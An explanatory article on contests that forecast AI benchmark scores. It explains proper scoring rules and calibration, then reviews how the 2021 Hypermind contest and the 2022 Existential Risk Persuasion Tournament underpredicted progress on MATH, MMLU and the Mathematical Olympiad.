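# Forecasting contests on AI benchmark scores and their systematic errors

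## How a contest on AI benchmark scores works

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most scores are percentages. For example, a system that solves 600 of 1,000 problems scores 60%. Since 2021 several groups have run contests in which people predict how high AI systems will score on a named benchmark by a named date. After that date, the organisers look up the score and grade the predictions.

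The contests exist largely because anyone can check a score on a particular test on a particular day, which leaves much less room for dispute than whether AI has reached "human level". In the first contest, which the forecasting platform Hypermind hosted in 2021, forecasts for tests of mathematics and general knowledge were far below the actual scores. Researchers and forecasters still disagree about how general that error was and whether it has gone away.

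### Questions and answers

A typical question is "What will be the best reported score on MATH on 30 June 2022?" MATH is a collection of competition problems. The best reported score, which researchers often call the state of the art, is the highest credible score published for any AI system by that date. Organisers then settle, or resolve, the question by its stated rule, and the time between a forecast and its resolution is called the lead time. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned the 2021 contest. For the questions due in June 2023, he counted the highest accuracy that anyone had credibly claimed for any machine-learning system, provided the system met conditions such as not having trained on the test questions (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

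Under such a rule, the answer depends on what people publish. The best reported score can only rise, and it rises on the day somebody announces a better result, sometimes by a large amount. Steinhardt mentions several improvements that would probably have raised the 2023 score on the knowledge test MMLU but did not affect the resolution because nobody had formally documented them for that test.

These contests draw on several groups of forecasters. Platforms such as Hypermind pay regular forecasters for accuracy on a wide range of subjects. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Domain experts are invited for their knowledge of the subject, here AI, and may never have made a formal forecast before. Open crowds form on sites like Metaculus, where any registered user can enter a prediction. These groups overlap, and their members read one another's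 work. Some entrants in a 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's account of the first contest's misses when explaining their own forecasts.

Contestants usually give a probability distribution over the possible scores. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred of Metaculus explain that forecasters on the site draw a curve over a fixed range and, if the question allows it, set aside some probability for results below or above that range. Preparing a forecast can take little time. Steinhardt writes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* that he based his entries for that year on a one-hour meeting of his research group. The members brainstormed considerations, looked up relevant facts, wrote down initial forecasts, discussed them and then revised them.

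Organisers combine the individual answers, most often by taking the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes its crowd forecast as a time-weighted median and claims that it beats most of its contributors because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of AI systems with human forecasters, likewise took separate medians for a group of superforecasters and a group from the general public. A median reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it cannot remove an error that the whole group shares. If nearly everyone's forecast is too low, the median will be too low as well.

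### Reading a forecast

Suppose the best score on some benchmark turns out to be 80%. Two forecasters, Nora and Walter, had both given a median forecast of 60%, meaning that each thought the result was as likely to land above 60% as below it. Nora was more confident. Her forecast was a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 5 percentage points, while Walter's had a standard deviation of 15 points.

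A 90% interval is the range to which a forecaster gives 90% probability, leaving 5% on either side. Nora's ran from about 52% to 68%, Walter's from about 35% to 85%, so the result fell inside his and well outside hers. The outcome percentile is the place of the true result within the forecast distribution. For Walter, 80% was at the 91st percentile: he had given a 9% chance to anything higher. For Nora it was beyond the 99.99th, since she had allowed a chance of only about one in 32,000. (Walter's curve also puts 0.4% of its probability above a score of 100%, which is impossible; the arithmetic here ignores that.)

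A single miss shows little about a forecaster. Over many questions, her errors are scatter if the results fall on both sides of her medians and the misses roughly cancel, and she has a bias if the results fall mostly on one side. The bias at issue in AI contests is underprediction, which means forecasting a lower score, or a later date, than what happened. Making intervals too narrow is a separate fault, because it concerns how sure she was rather than where she put her median. A forecaster with no bias may still find a third of the results outside her 90% intervals. Steinhardt thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

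Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017) point out in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with the R package scoringRules* that raw weather forecasts made from many parallel simulations tend to have both the wrong centre and too little spread. Statisticians correct the two faults with separate adjustments.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. About 10% of results fall above her 90th percentile and about half above her median, so the percentiles at which results fall in her forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100. These percentiles cluster near 100 if she predicts too low, and near both 0 and 100 if her intervals are too narrow. A calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful, since someone who always repeats the long-run average can be calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*,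 therefore recommend looking for the sharpest calibrated forecasts, meaning those with the most concentrated distributions.

They also discuss a case in which evenly spread percentiles mislead. A master forecaster assigns each question at random to one of three students. One always aims too high, one always aims too low by the same amount, and one aims correctly but spreads the probability too widely. Every forecast is faulty, yet the pooled percentiles look almost perfectly even. Something similar could happen in a contest if forecasts were too low on one kind of test and too high on another.

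Another difficulty is that AI contests have few questions, and those questions are not independent. In June 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics held the record on MATH. A forecaster who misjudged GPT-4 would have been wrong on both tests, and counting this as two independent errors would overstate the evidence against her.

### Scoring a forecast

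To pay or rank forecasters, organisers need a formula that turns a forecast distribution and a result into a score. Paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome encourages them to exaggerate. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. A forecaster asked whether it will show a six earns 0.72 on average by honestly answering 17%, but 0.80 by answering 5%.

A proper scoring rule closes that loophole: under it, stating one's true belief is the best policy. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty that a forecaster should expect if she believes Q and states P. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the rule proper if

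$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q)$$

for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Lower is better here, though some platforms flip the sign. For yes-or-no questions a common choice is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

For a benchmark score, which can take many values, contests mostly use one of two rules. The logarithmic score is

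$$\mathrm{LogS}(F, y) = -\ln f(y),$$

where y is the result and f(y) is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at that result. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx.$$

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, and the second term is 1 if the result was x or lower and 0 otherwise. One can read the integral as the sum of the Brier scores on a long series of yes-or-no questions ("Will the score be 50% or lower?", "51% or lower?" and so on). CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast, here percentage points. If a forecaster gives a single number instead of a distribution, CRPS equals the absolute difference between that number and the result (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

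For a bell curve with median μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution, which scoringrules' *Parametric forecast distributions*, a page of software documentation, lists:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right], \qquad z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve. z is the number of standard deviations between the result and the median, which is 4 for Nora and 1.33 for Walter.

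| | Nora (narrow) | Walter (wide) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 60% | 60% |
| Standard deviation | 5 points | 15 points |
| 90% interval | 52% to 68% | 35% to 85% |
| Outcome percentile of 80% | above 99.99th | 91st |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 17.2 points | 12.8 points |

Walter wins under both scoring rules, although both medians were wrong by the same 20 points. His lead is moderate under CRPS but enormous under the logarithmic score, because his curve was about 400 times as high as Nora's at the actual result. A point forecast of 60% would have scored 20 under CRPS, so Nora's narrow spread improved her score a little and Walter's wide spread improved his more.

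But Walter's caution would have hurt his score if the result had been 62%. Nora would have won, with a CRPS of 1.5 points against his 3.6 and a logarithmic score of 2.6 against 3.6. With these two curves, she beats him under either rule whenever the result is within about seven points of 60%.

The two rules differ mainly in how they treat probability placed close to the result but not on it. Gneiting and Raftery observe that CRPS gives credit for this and the logarithmic score does not. The logarithmic score also sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident miss. Metaculus limits the penalty by adding a thin uniform layer to every curve, which would cut Nora's from 10.5 to about 9.0 on a question running from 0% to 100%. No proper rule is correct for all purposes, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited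 data.

A score also doesn't show why a forecast went wrong. Nora's 17.2 could come from a lasting bias or from an unlucky year with overconfident intervals. Jordan and colleagues emphasise that scoring rules are for comparing forecasters. Diagnosing a fault takes medians and outcome percentiles over many questions. Comparisons between platforms also need some care, because Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, while Steinhardt compared forecasts as they stood at roughly the same date, about a year before resolution.

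### The tests

The contests have used tests of several kinds:

- MATH: free-response problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level.
- QuALITY: multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.
- FrontierMath: original problems that mathematicians wrote for the test, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to research level, with answers that a program can check.
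- LiveCodeBench Pro: problems from programming competitions, which the curators keep collecting so that new systems are less likely to have seen them in training.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real reports of bugs and requested changes in open-source Python projects, for which the system must write code that passes the project's tests.
- Cybench: 40 tasks from professional computer-security competitions, in which the system must break into a deliberately vulnerable target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
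- OSWorld: everyday tasks on a desktop computer, which the system carries out by operating real applications.
- RE-Bench: open-ended engineering tasks from AI research, on which human experts worked too, for comparison.
- METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems.

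Percentage scores have a ceiling, unlike METR's time horizon. Near the ceiling, a test can no longer distinguish between systems, which researchers call saturation. On many tests, the best score also rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top, so people who extrapolate trends often convert scores to log-odds, which turns this S-shaped curve into a straight line.

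### Four views of the record

Some observers think forecasters persistently underestimate progress, and that the misses of the first contest have recurred on newer and harder tests. Others think informed forecasters are now about right. Steinhardt moved towards this view after the 2023 results, when he became more optimistic about experts with some training and the right incentives. A third group thinks forecasts are too low on some tests and too high on others, and that the early misses in mathematics were never a sign of a general bias. Still others would replace judgment with trend lines, because they think a curve through past scores predicts the next ones at least as well as people do.

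## The first contest, 2021 to 2022

Steinhardt's research group commissioned a forecasting contest in 2021. Its forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% at the end of June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%.

### The questions

Hypermind opened the contest in August 2021 and took forecasts until the end of September. According to *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya, 2023), the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy funded it. Two of the six questions concerned the computing power that countries and organisations use for AI, and Steinhardt left these out when he evaluated the forecasts. For each of the other four, entrants forecast the best reported score on one benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Lead times therefore ranged from about nine months to almost four years.

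Two of the four benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise simple actions that people perform with everyday objects in short video clips. The fourth was adversarially robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is how accurately a system sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as ships and frogs, after an attacker has altered them slightly to mislead it. Steinhardt regarded the fourth as a measure of safety and the other three as measures of capability.

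Each question had a prize pool of $5,000 across its four dates. Later dates paid more, with total prizes for the six questions rising from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so Steinhardt put the average payout at about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per date. One entrant complained that forecasters wrote very little about their reasoning, since people who compete for a fixed pool gain nothing by helping each other. As a result, anyone studying the contest now has the forecasts but little of the reasoning behind them.

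The rules on which results counted were fairly generous. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* quotes the MMLU rules in full. They banned training on the test questions but did not require a model to be available to the public. A paper or an official announcement by an industry lab was enough, and a public leaderboard decided doubtful cases.

### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Place in the forecast distribution |
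|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points | Upper tail, inside the 90% interval |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Lower tail, inside the 90% interval |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters made their predictions, and they expected it to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. According to Ajeya's description of their forecast distribution, they thought any score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

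The size of the expected gain on MMLU depends on the starting point. Ajeya gives 44%, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 when the benchmark came out in 2020. One entrant noted a record of 49.8% at the time of the contest. Starting from 49.8%, forecasters expected a gain of about 7 points, and the actual gain was about 18. The 10-point miss was smaller than the one on MATH, but the result was still outside the 90% interval.

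If the forecasts had been calibrated and the four questions independent, two or more results would have fallen outside their 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. The questions were not fully independent, since language models set the records on both MATH and MMLU. Hypermind's interface also capped the width of some forecasts, which probably made some intervals narrower than the forecasters wanted. So the first round gives decent evidence that forecasters misjudged language models, but much weaker evidence about AI as a whole. Three results were above the median forecast and one was below, which would be unremarkable for a forecaster with no bias.

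The CIFAR-10 result is the exception, because forecasters expected systems to become more resistant to attack than they did. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, since it suggested that machine learning's capabilities were advancing quickly and its safety properties slowly. The evidence for that reading is thin, because it comes from one safety benchmark and the result was inside the 90% interval. Still, the result counts against the idea that forecasters underestimate all progress in AI.

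Comparing the sizes of the errors can also mislead, because a best reported score never falls. The median forecast for MATH was 5.8 points above the existing record, so it could be too high by at most 5.8 points but too low by up to 87. On a new and difficult test, a forecaster whose medians are too high as often as too low may therefore still show a large average error toward underprediction, since her overpredictions are all small.

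### A record on the last day

The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a language model that Google researchers built for mathematics and science. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced it on Google's research blog on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved. Steinhardt was told the timing was a coincidence. Ajeya dates the paper to 29 June, but either date was early enough for the result to count.

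The previous published record was still the 6.9% from the paper that introduced MATH. If Google had announced Minerva one day later, on 1 July, the question would have resolved at 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high rather than too low by the largest margin in the contest. Forecasts would then have been too high on two benchmarks and too low on two, and Steinhardt would have had difficulty using MATH to argue that progress was faster than expected.

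Published scores had fallen well behind what existing systems could do, so the error was not an accident of timing. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes Minerva, also reports a score of 19.1% on MATH for davinci-002, the newest model that OpenAI then offered to the public. An earlier team had tested the same model on only 90 of the MATH problems and had changed their format, so its result was hard to compare. If somebody had run davinci-002 on the whole test and published the score before the deadline, the forecast would have been 6.4 points too low even without Minerva.

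Google built Minerva from PaLM, its general-purpose language model, whose largest version scored 8.8% on MATH. Training this version further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics raised the score to 33.6%. The researchers then had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer, a technique called majority voting, which raised the score to 50.3%. Even without voting, the score was far above 20%, a level forecasters had thought extremely unlikely.

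Neither leaked answers nor credit for bad reasoning comes close to explaining the 37.6-point gap. Some MATH problems are on the web, so the model might have seen the answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that a mid-sized version of Minerva had solved with the most agreement among its solutions, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and found none. They also reworded 20 solved problems or changed the numbers, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. The test checks only the final answer, so a system can get credit for bad reasoning. The researchers read a sample of the mid-sized model's correct answers and estimated that about 8% rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning.

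The publication rule had the opposite effect on MMLU. Minerva scored 75.0% on the benchmark's science and mathematics subjects, where the previous record was 54.9%, but its paper gave no overall score for the 57 subjects, so the official result stayed at 67.5%. Steinhardt calculated that combining Minerva with Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that held the previous record on those subjects, would have given 74.2%. By that calculation, the MMLU forecast was about 17 points below what existing systems could do, compared with about 10 points below the official result.

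### The later dates

The one-day margin mattered only for the first resolution date, because Minerva's score was already more than double the 21% that the 2021 forecasters expected on MATH for June 2023. They expected 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025.

Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) asked about the same dates as Hypermind from 2023 on. Metaculus resolved the 2023 question at 69.6%. The official results for 2024 and 2025 are less clear, and in October 2025 the site still listed its question as awaiting resolution. A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), asked for the record at the start of 2025 and resolved at 94.8%. Since a record cannot fall, the June 2024 result was between 69.6% and 94.8%, and the June 2025 result was at least 94.8%, if the questions counted the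 same scores.

| MATH on 30 June | Forecast in 2021 | Result | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 points |
| 2024 | 31% | 69.6% to 94.8% | 38.6 to 63.8 points |
| 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | At least 42.8 points |

The proviso matters because rules on calculators and other tools make a large difference to scores on competition mathematics. The problems also differed, since by 2025 developers often reported scores on a subset of 500 MATH problems rather than the full test. But no plausible difference in rules or problems would account for 40 points. Forecasters had put the 2025 score between roughly 40% and 60%, so the result was far outside their range. In March 2025, three months before the last date, the median forecast on Metaculus was 97.2%.

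Most of the error in the four forecasts was there from the first year, so the four misses are not four separate pieces of evidence. The errors can be compared in log-odds, where a score of 50% is 0, 73% is about 1, and 27% is about −1. The forecast for June 2022 was 1.9 units too low, and the forecast for June 2023 was 2.2 units too low. Forecasters had expected a gain of 0.6 units between those dates, and the actual gain was 0.8, so their estimate of a normal year's progress was not far off for that year. They had missed the earlier jump to 50.3%, and could not correct for it in forecasts made in 2021. Progress then sped up again, and from June 2023 to the end of 2024 the record gained about 2.1 units, or 1.4 a year, roughly twice the pace that the 2021 forecasts implied for that period.

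The 2021 forecasts for MMLU were probably poor for the later dates too, because GPT-4 reached 86.4% by mid-2023. Ajeya notes that this was already close to the expert level of 89.8%.

### What researchers expected

The MATH forecasts, which came in August 2021, surprised Steinhardt, but he assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong. His group had created the benchmark, and the paper that introduced it reported that accuracy rose only very slowly as models got larger. He had expected MATH to remain difficult for some time. He called the forecast of more than 50% by 2025 "a big update" and was not sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He calculated that the forecast trend was consistent with 80% by about 2028, which he said "still just seems wild". The record score passed 80% before the end of 2024.

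His surprise was reasonable given how people score on the test. The computer science students who tried a sample of problems got between 40% and 90% right, although they worked by hand and had only an hour for 20 problems. Ajeya thinks most college-educated adults would get well under half.

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He had expected slower progress than they did, and he considered himself "somewhat" more optimistic about the pace of progress than the median researcher, though some of his students said "much". He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what any model could do.

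As Steinhardt acknowledged, the argument has an obvious weakness because nobody in the field had registered a forecast. In 2021 he had published only a reaction to other people's numbers, with no distribution that anyone could score. He inferred the median researcher's view from his impression of his colleagues, and he said a year later that the expert views he had in mind came from informal hallway conversations. People may say careless things in such conversations that they would revise if they had to put down a number. Ajeya looked for other advance predictions by machine-learning researchers and found none.

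The closest thing to systematic evidence is a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016 and again in mid-2022, on when machine-learning experts expected AI to reach various milestones. According to Ajeya, the experts in 2022 expected AI to need years before it could do some tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months. That supports the claim that researchers underestimated language models, but it doesn't show that they would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, who did not answer the same questions. Steinhardt invited researchers who wanted to defend their reputation to register forecasts for the following year, and he registered his own.

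## The case that forecasters are persistently too slow: the 2022 tournament

A larger contest was already running when Steinhardt invited researchers to register forecasts in the summer of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October of that year. Its 169 participants forecast the risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with nearer-term developments such as AI benchmark scores.

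The institute published its first accuracy results in September 2025. It reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. This is better evidence of persistent underprediction than the first contest, because the XPT forecasters put in far more work, they could discuss the questions with one another, and some of them knew how badly the 2021 forecasters had done.

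### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

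Unlike Hypermind, the XPT organisers rewarded not only accuracy but also written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The tournament's organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups to shared estimates. Scott Alexander reported in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that this did not happen. On AI, the superforecasters moved closer to one another, but the experts moved apart. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the tournament data, measures the spread of individual median forecasts. On the date of advanced AI, the spread shrank by 38% among superforecasters over the tournament and grew by 35% among domain experts. Another question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. On that question,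 the spread shrank by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among domain experts, but only five domain experts answered it, so one person's change of mind could have caused most of the increase.

### Four results on AI

The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute bases its main finding about AI on four results, three of them benchmark scores. The fourth came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for top high-school mathematicians, where AI systems first performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

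| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The 9.3% for MATH is almost certainly the probability superforecasters gave to the actual score or anything higher, because a benchmark score can take so many values that the probability of any exact one is close to zero. That puts the result at about the 91st percentile of their forecast, the same as in Walter's case. The Olympiad question was about a date, so the 2.3% is the probability superforecasters gave to a gold medal coming that early.

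These figures do not show how many points the forecasts missed by, because they also depend on how wide each forecast was.

On this reading, all three benchmark results were inside the superforecasters' 90% intervals, although MATH and MMLU, which had both been outside in the first contest, were close to the upper edge. For the domain experts, the results were at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles, which would be unremarkable for a calibrated forecaster. Only the Olympiad result seriously surprised both groups.

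Accounts of the tournament differ on which dates the benchmark questions covered. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in a post on X that participants had predicted scores "by June 2025", but Steinhardt, who examined the forecasts in 2023, found that the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030.

The numbers fit a 2024 deadline better than a June 2025 one. The domain experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. If they gave a 21.4% chance to the actual result or anything higher, that result was in the high 80s. By January 2025 the record on Barnett's Metaculus question was already 94.8%, almost exactly the experts' 95th percentile. With a June 2025 deadline, the probability would therefore have been about 5% or less.

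A score in the high 80s is also plausible for mid-2024. GPT-4 had reached 84.3% by August 2023 with a tool that let it run code, although forecasters disagreed about whether such scores should count. If the mid-2024 score was in the high 80s, Hypermind's forecast of 31% for June 2024 was more than 50 points too low, while the XPT experts' median was less than 10 points too low. The experts made their forecast a year later than Hypermind's entrants and knew about Minerva.

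### The forecasts of July 2022

The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were much lower than their final ones. In the opening stage, they gave a 5% chance that the 2024 score would be above 55%. Google announced on 30 June that Minerva had scored 50.3%, less than five points below that threshold. The median first-stage forecast came in around July, so the superforecasters answered either shortly before or shortly after the announcement.

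Steinhardt attributes the superforecasters' low forecasts to their failure to anticipate Minerva. The AI experts gave much higher forecasts at the same stage, but he points out that they may have heard about Minerva in time. He also allows that some superforecasters may have run out of time. Even so, he takes the episode as evidence that the superforecasters' intuitions were miscalibrated, because they thought a score above 55% in two years was very unlikely when a system had already almost reached that level.

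The forecasters had earlier given only a 5% chance to all scores above 55%. By October they gave 9.3% to the actual result, which was probably in the high 80s. One entrant cited the first contest's miss on MATH as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The months of discussion and further reading had at least made more of them aware of a published score, but did little to reconcile the two groups' views on the larger questions.

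In August 2023, Steinhardt compared the superforecasters' new range with the Metaculus crowd's forecast, which was still higher. The crowd had another year of information, and its median for 2024 was about 90% on both MATH and MMLU. It gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the domain experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. The actual results on both tests were below the 95th percentiles of both the superforecasters and the domain experts.

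### How much four results can show

All four results showed faster progress than either group had forecast. Fisher's method is one way to judge how unusual that is. It multiplies a group's four probabilities together and calculates how often a calibrated forecaster would get a product that small. If the questions were independent, this would happen about once in 130 sets of four for the superforecasters and about once in eight for the domain experts. The case against the superforecasters is therefore fairly strong, but the experts' record could easily be bad luck.

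As in the first contest, the questions were not independent. Language models set the benchmark records and won the gold medals, and two of the four questions are about competition mathematics, so the table may show only one large miss. It was a second miss after the one in the Hypermind contest, but it is weaker evidence of persistent slowness than a miss in an unrelated contest would be, because both contests included MATH and MMLU and both sets of forecasters were predicting the same rapid improvement in the same kind of system.

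The comparison between the groups also depends on only a few people. If as few domain experts answered the benchmark questions as answered the one about Bostrom, the 21.4% for MATH summarises the opinions of about five people, and a different five might have been as pessimistic as the superforecasters.

Other forecasts from the same tournament support the persistence view. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest models grows by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%. The experts, who here also included specialists in other risks, gave a range of 6% to 20%. At 11% a year, spending rises by half in four years, while at 34% it triples. Epoch's estimates of training efficiency correspond to improvement by a factor of 1.6 to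 4.5 a year, and the superforecasters' to a factor of 1.2 to 1.6.

These disagreements are with another organisation's estimates, not with known outcomes. But someone who expects developers to increase spending slowly will naturally expect scores to rise slowly too. So the low benchmark forecasts may have come from a general view of how fast the field was moving, rather than just from bad guesses about particular tests.

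At least one forecast about QuALITY was too high. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022) asked about the benchmark's harder questions, with a scoring formula that deducts points for wrong answers. The 36 forecasters had a median of 80.6 and gave only a 25% chance to a score below 71.4. The result in January 2025 was 69.7, about 11 points below their median, whereas the XPT forecasts for QuALITY had been too low. The two results are compatible because the formula and the subset of questions differ, but they make it harder to believe that forecasters underestimate AI on every question.

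### The Olympiad

The gold medal is the most striking result in the table and the one that depends most on luck in timing. Google and OpenAI each announced in July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's model earned 35 of 42 points, according to the company's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). Three former Olympiad medallists graded its proofs for the company.

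Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that this was just enough for gold, and that the problems were unusually easy. An Olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 there was only one hard problem, which neither model solved. Epoch relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, who has rated the problems back to 2000. Only one other year since then had at least five problems as easy as the five that the models solved. With a normal set of problems, the systems might well have fallen short of gold, and the forecasters' estimate would have looked better for at least another year.

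Epoch's argument does not justify the 2022 forecasts, though. Epoch says the medal added little to what close observers already knew in July 2025, because earlier systems had been near that level. A specialised Google system had solved four of the six problems in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that another of its systems had solved a medium-hard problem from the American national olympiad. If the medal was only a small step by then, the forecasters of 2022 had missed most of the progress that led up to it. An easy set of problems can explain why gold came in 2025 and not a year or two later, but not why superforecasters had given that only a 1-in-43 chance.

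At least one AI researcher gave a lower forecast than the Hypermind median of 52%. In 2021, Steinhardt asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's result, to forecast progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted 30% on MATH and thought that everyone else was too optimistic. The record had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025. This is a single anecdote, which Wei told because the contrast was so large, but it fits Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues in 2021.

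### Climate technology as a comparison

If forecasters were simply reluctant to predict rapid change, they should have underestimated other technologies as well. The XPT results on climate technology show the opposite. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median forecasts for two technologies with their actual state in 2024:

| In 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
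| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost about twice as much as the domain experts had expected, and their forecast for captured carbon dioxide was 60 times too high, so general caution about technology cannot explain the errors on AI. There are at least two other possible explanations. Something about AI in particular may mislead forecasters, in which case they should keep underestimating it. Or they may expect every technology to progress at a moderate pace, and so underestimate fast-moving fields and overestimate slow ones. In that case, they would start to overestimate AI if its progress slowed below that pace. Two climate questions and four AI results are too few to tell which explanation is right.

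The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate technology. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore come from optimism about their own subject rather than better knowledge of it.

Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. The tournament's best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual forecasters did not beat simple algorithms. Many of the resolved questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and anyone who gave those events a low probability scored well on them. A participant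 could therefore be badly wrong about AI and still have a good overall score.

### Long-run risk and the questions for 2030

The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to decide whose views on distant risks deserve more trust. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts at 6%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups differed most on AI. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI benchmarks, which might be a reason to give their low estimates of the danger less weight.

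The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy, compared their estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, so the resolved questions did little to distinguish them from everyone else. Underpredicting a score on the MATH benchmark is therefore evidence about how well someone forecasts the next two years of AI progress, but very weak evidence about the probability of extinction.

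The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, both groups will have been surprised again, the superforecasters more severely. If he doesn't, we will learn almost nothing about which group was right, because both considered that by far the more likely outcome.

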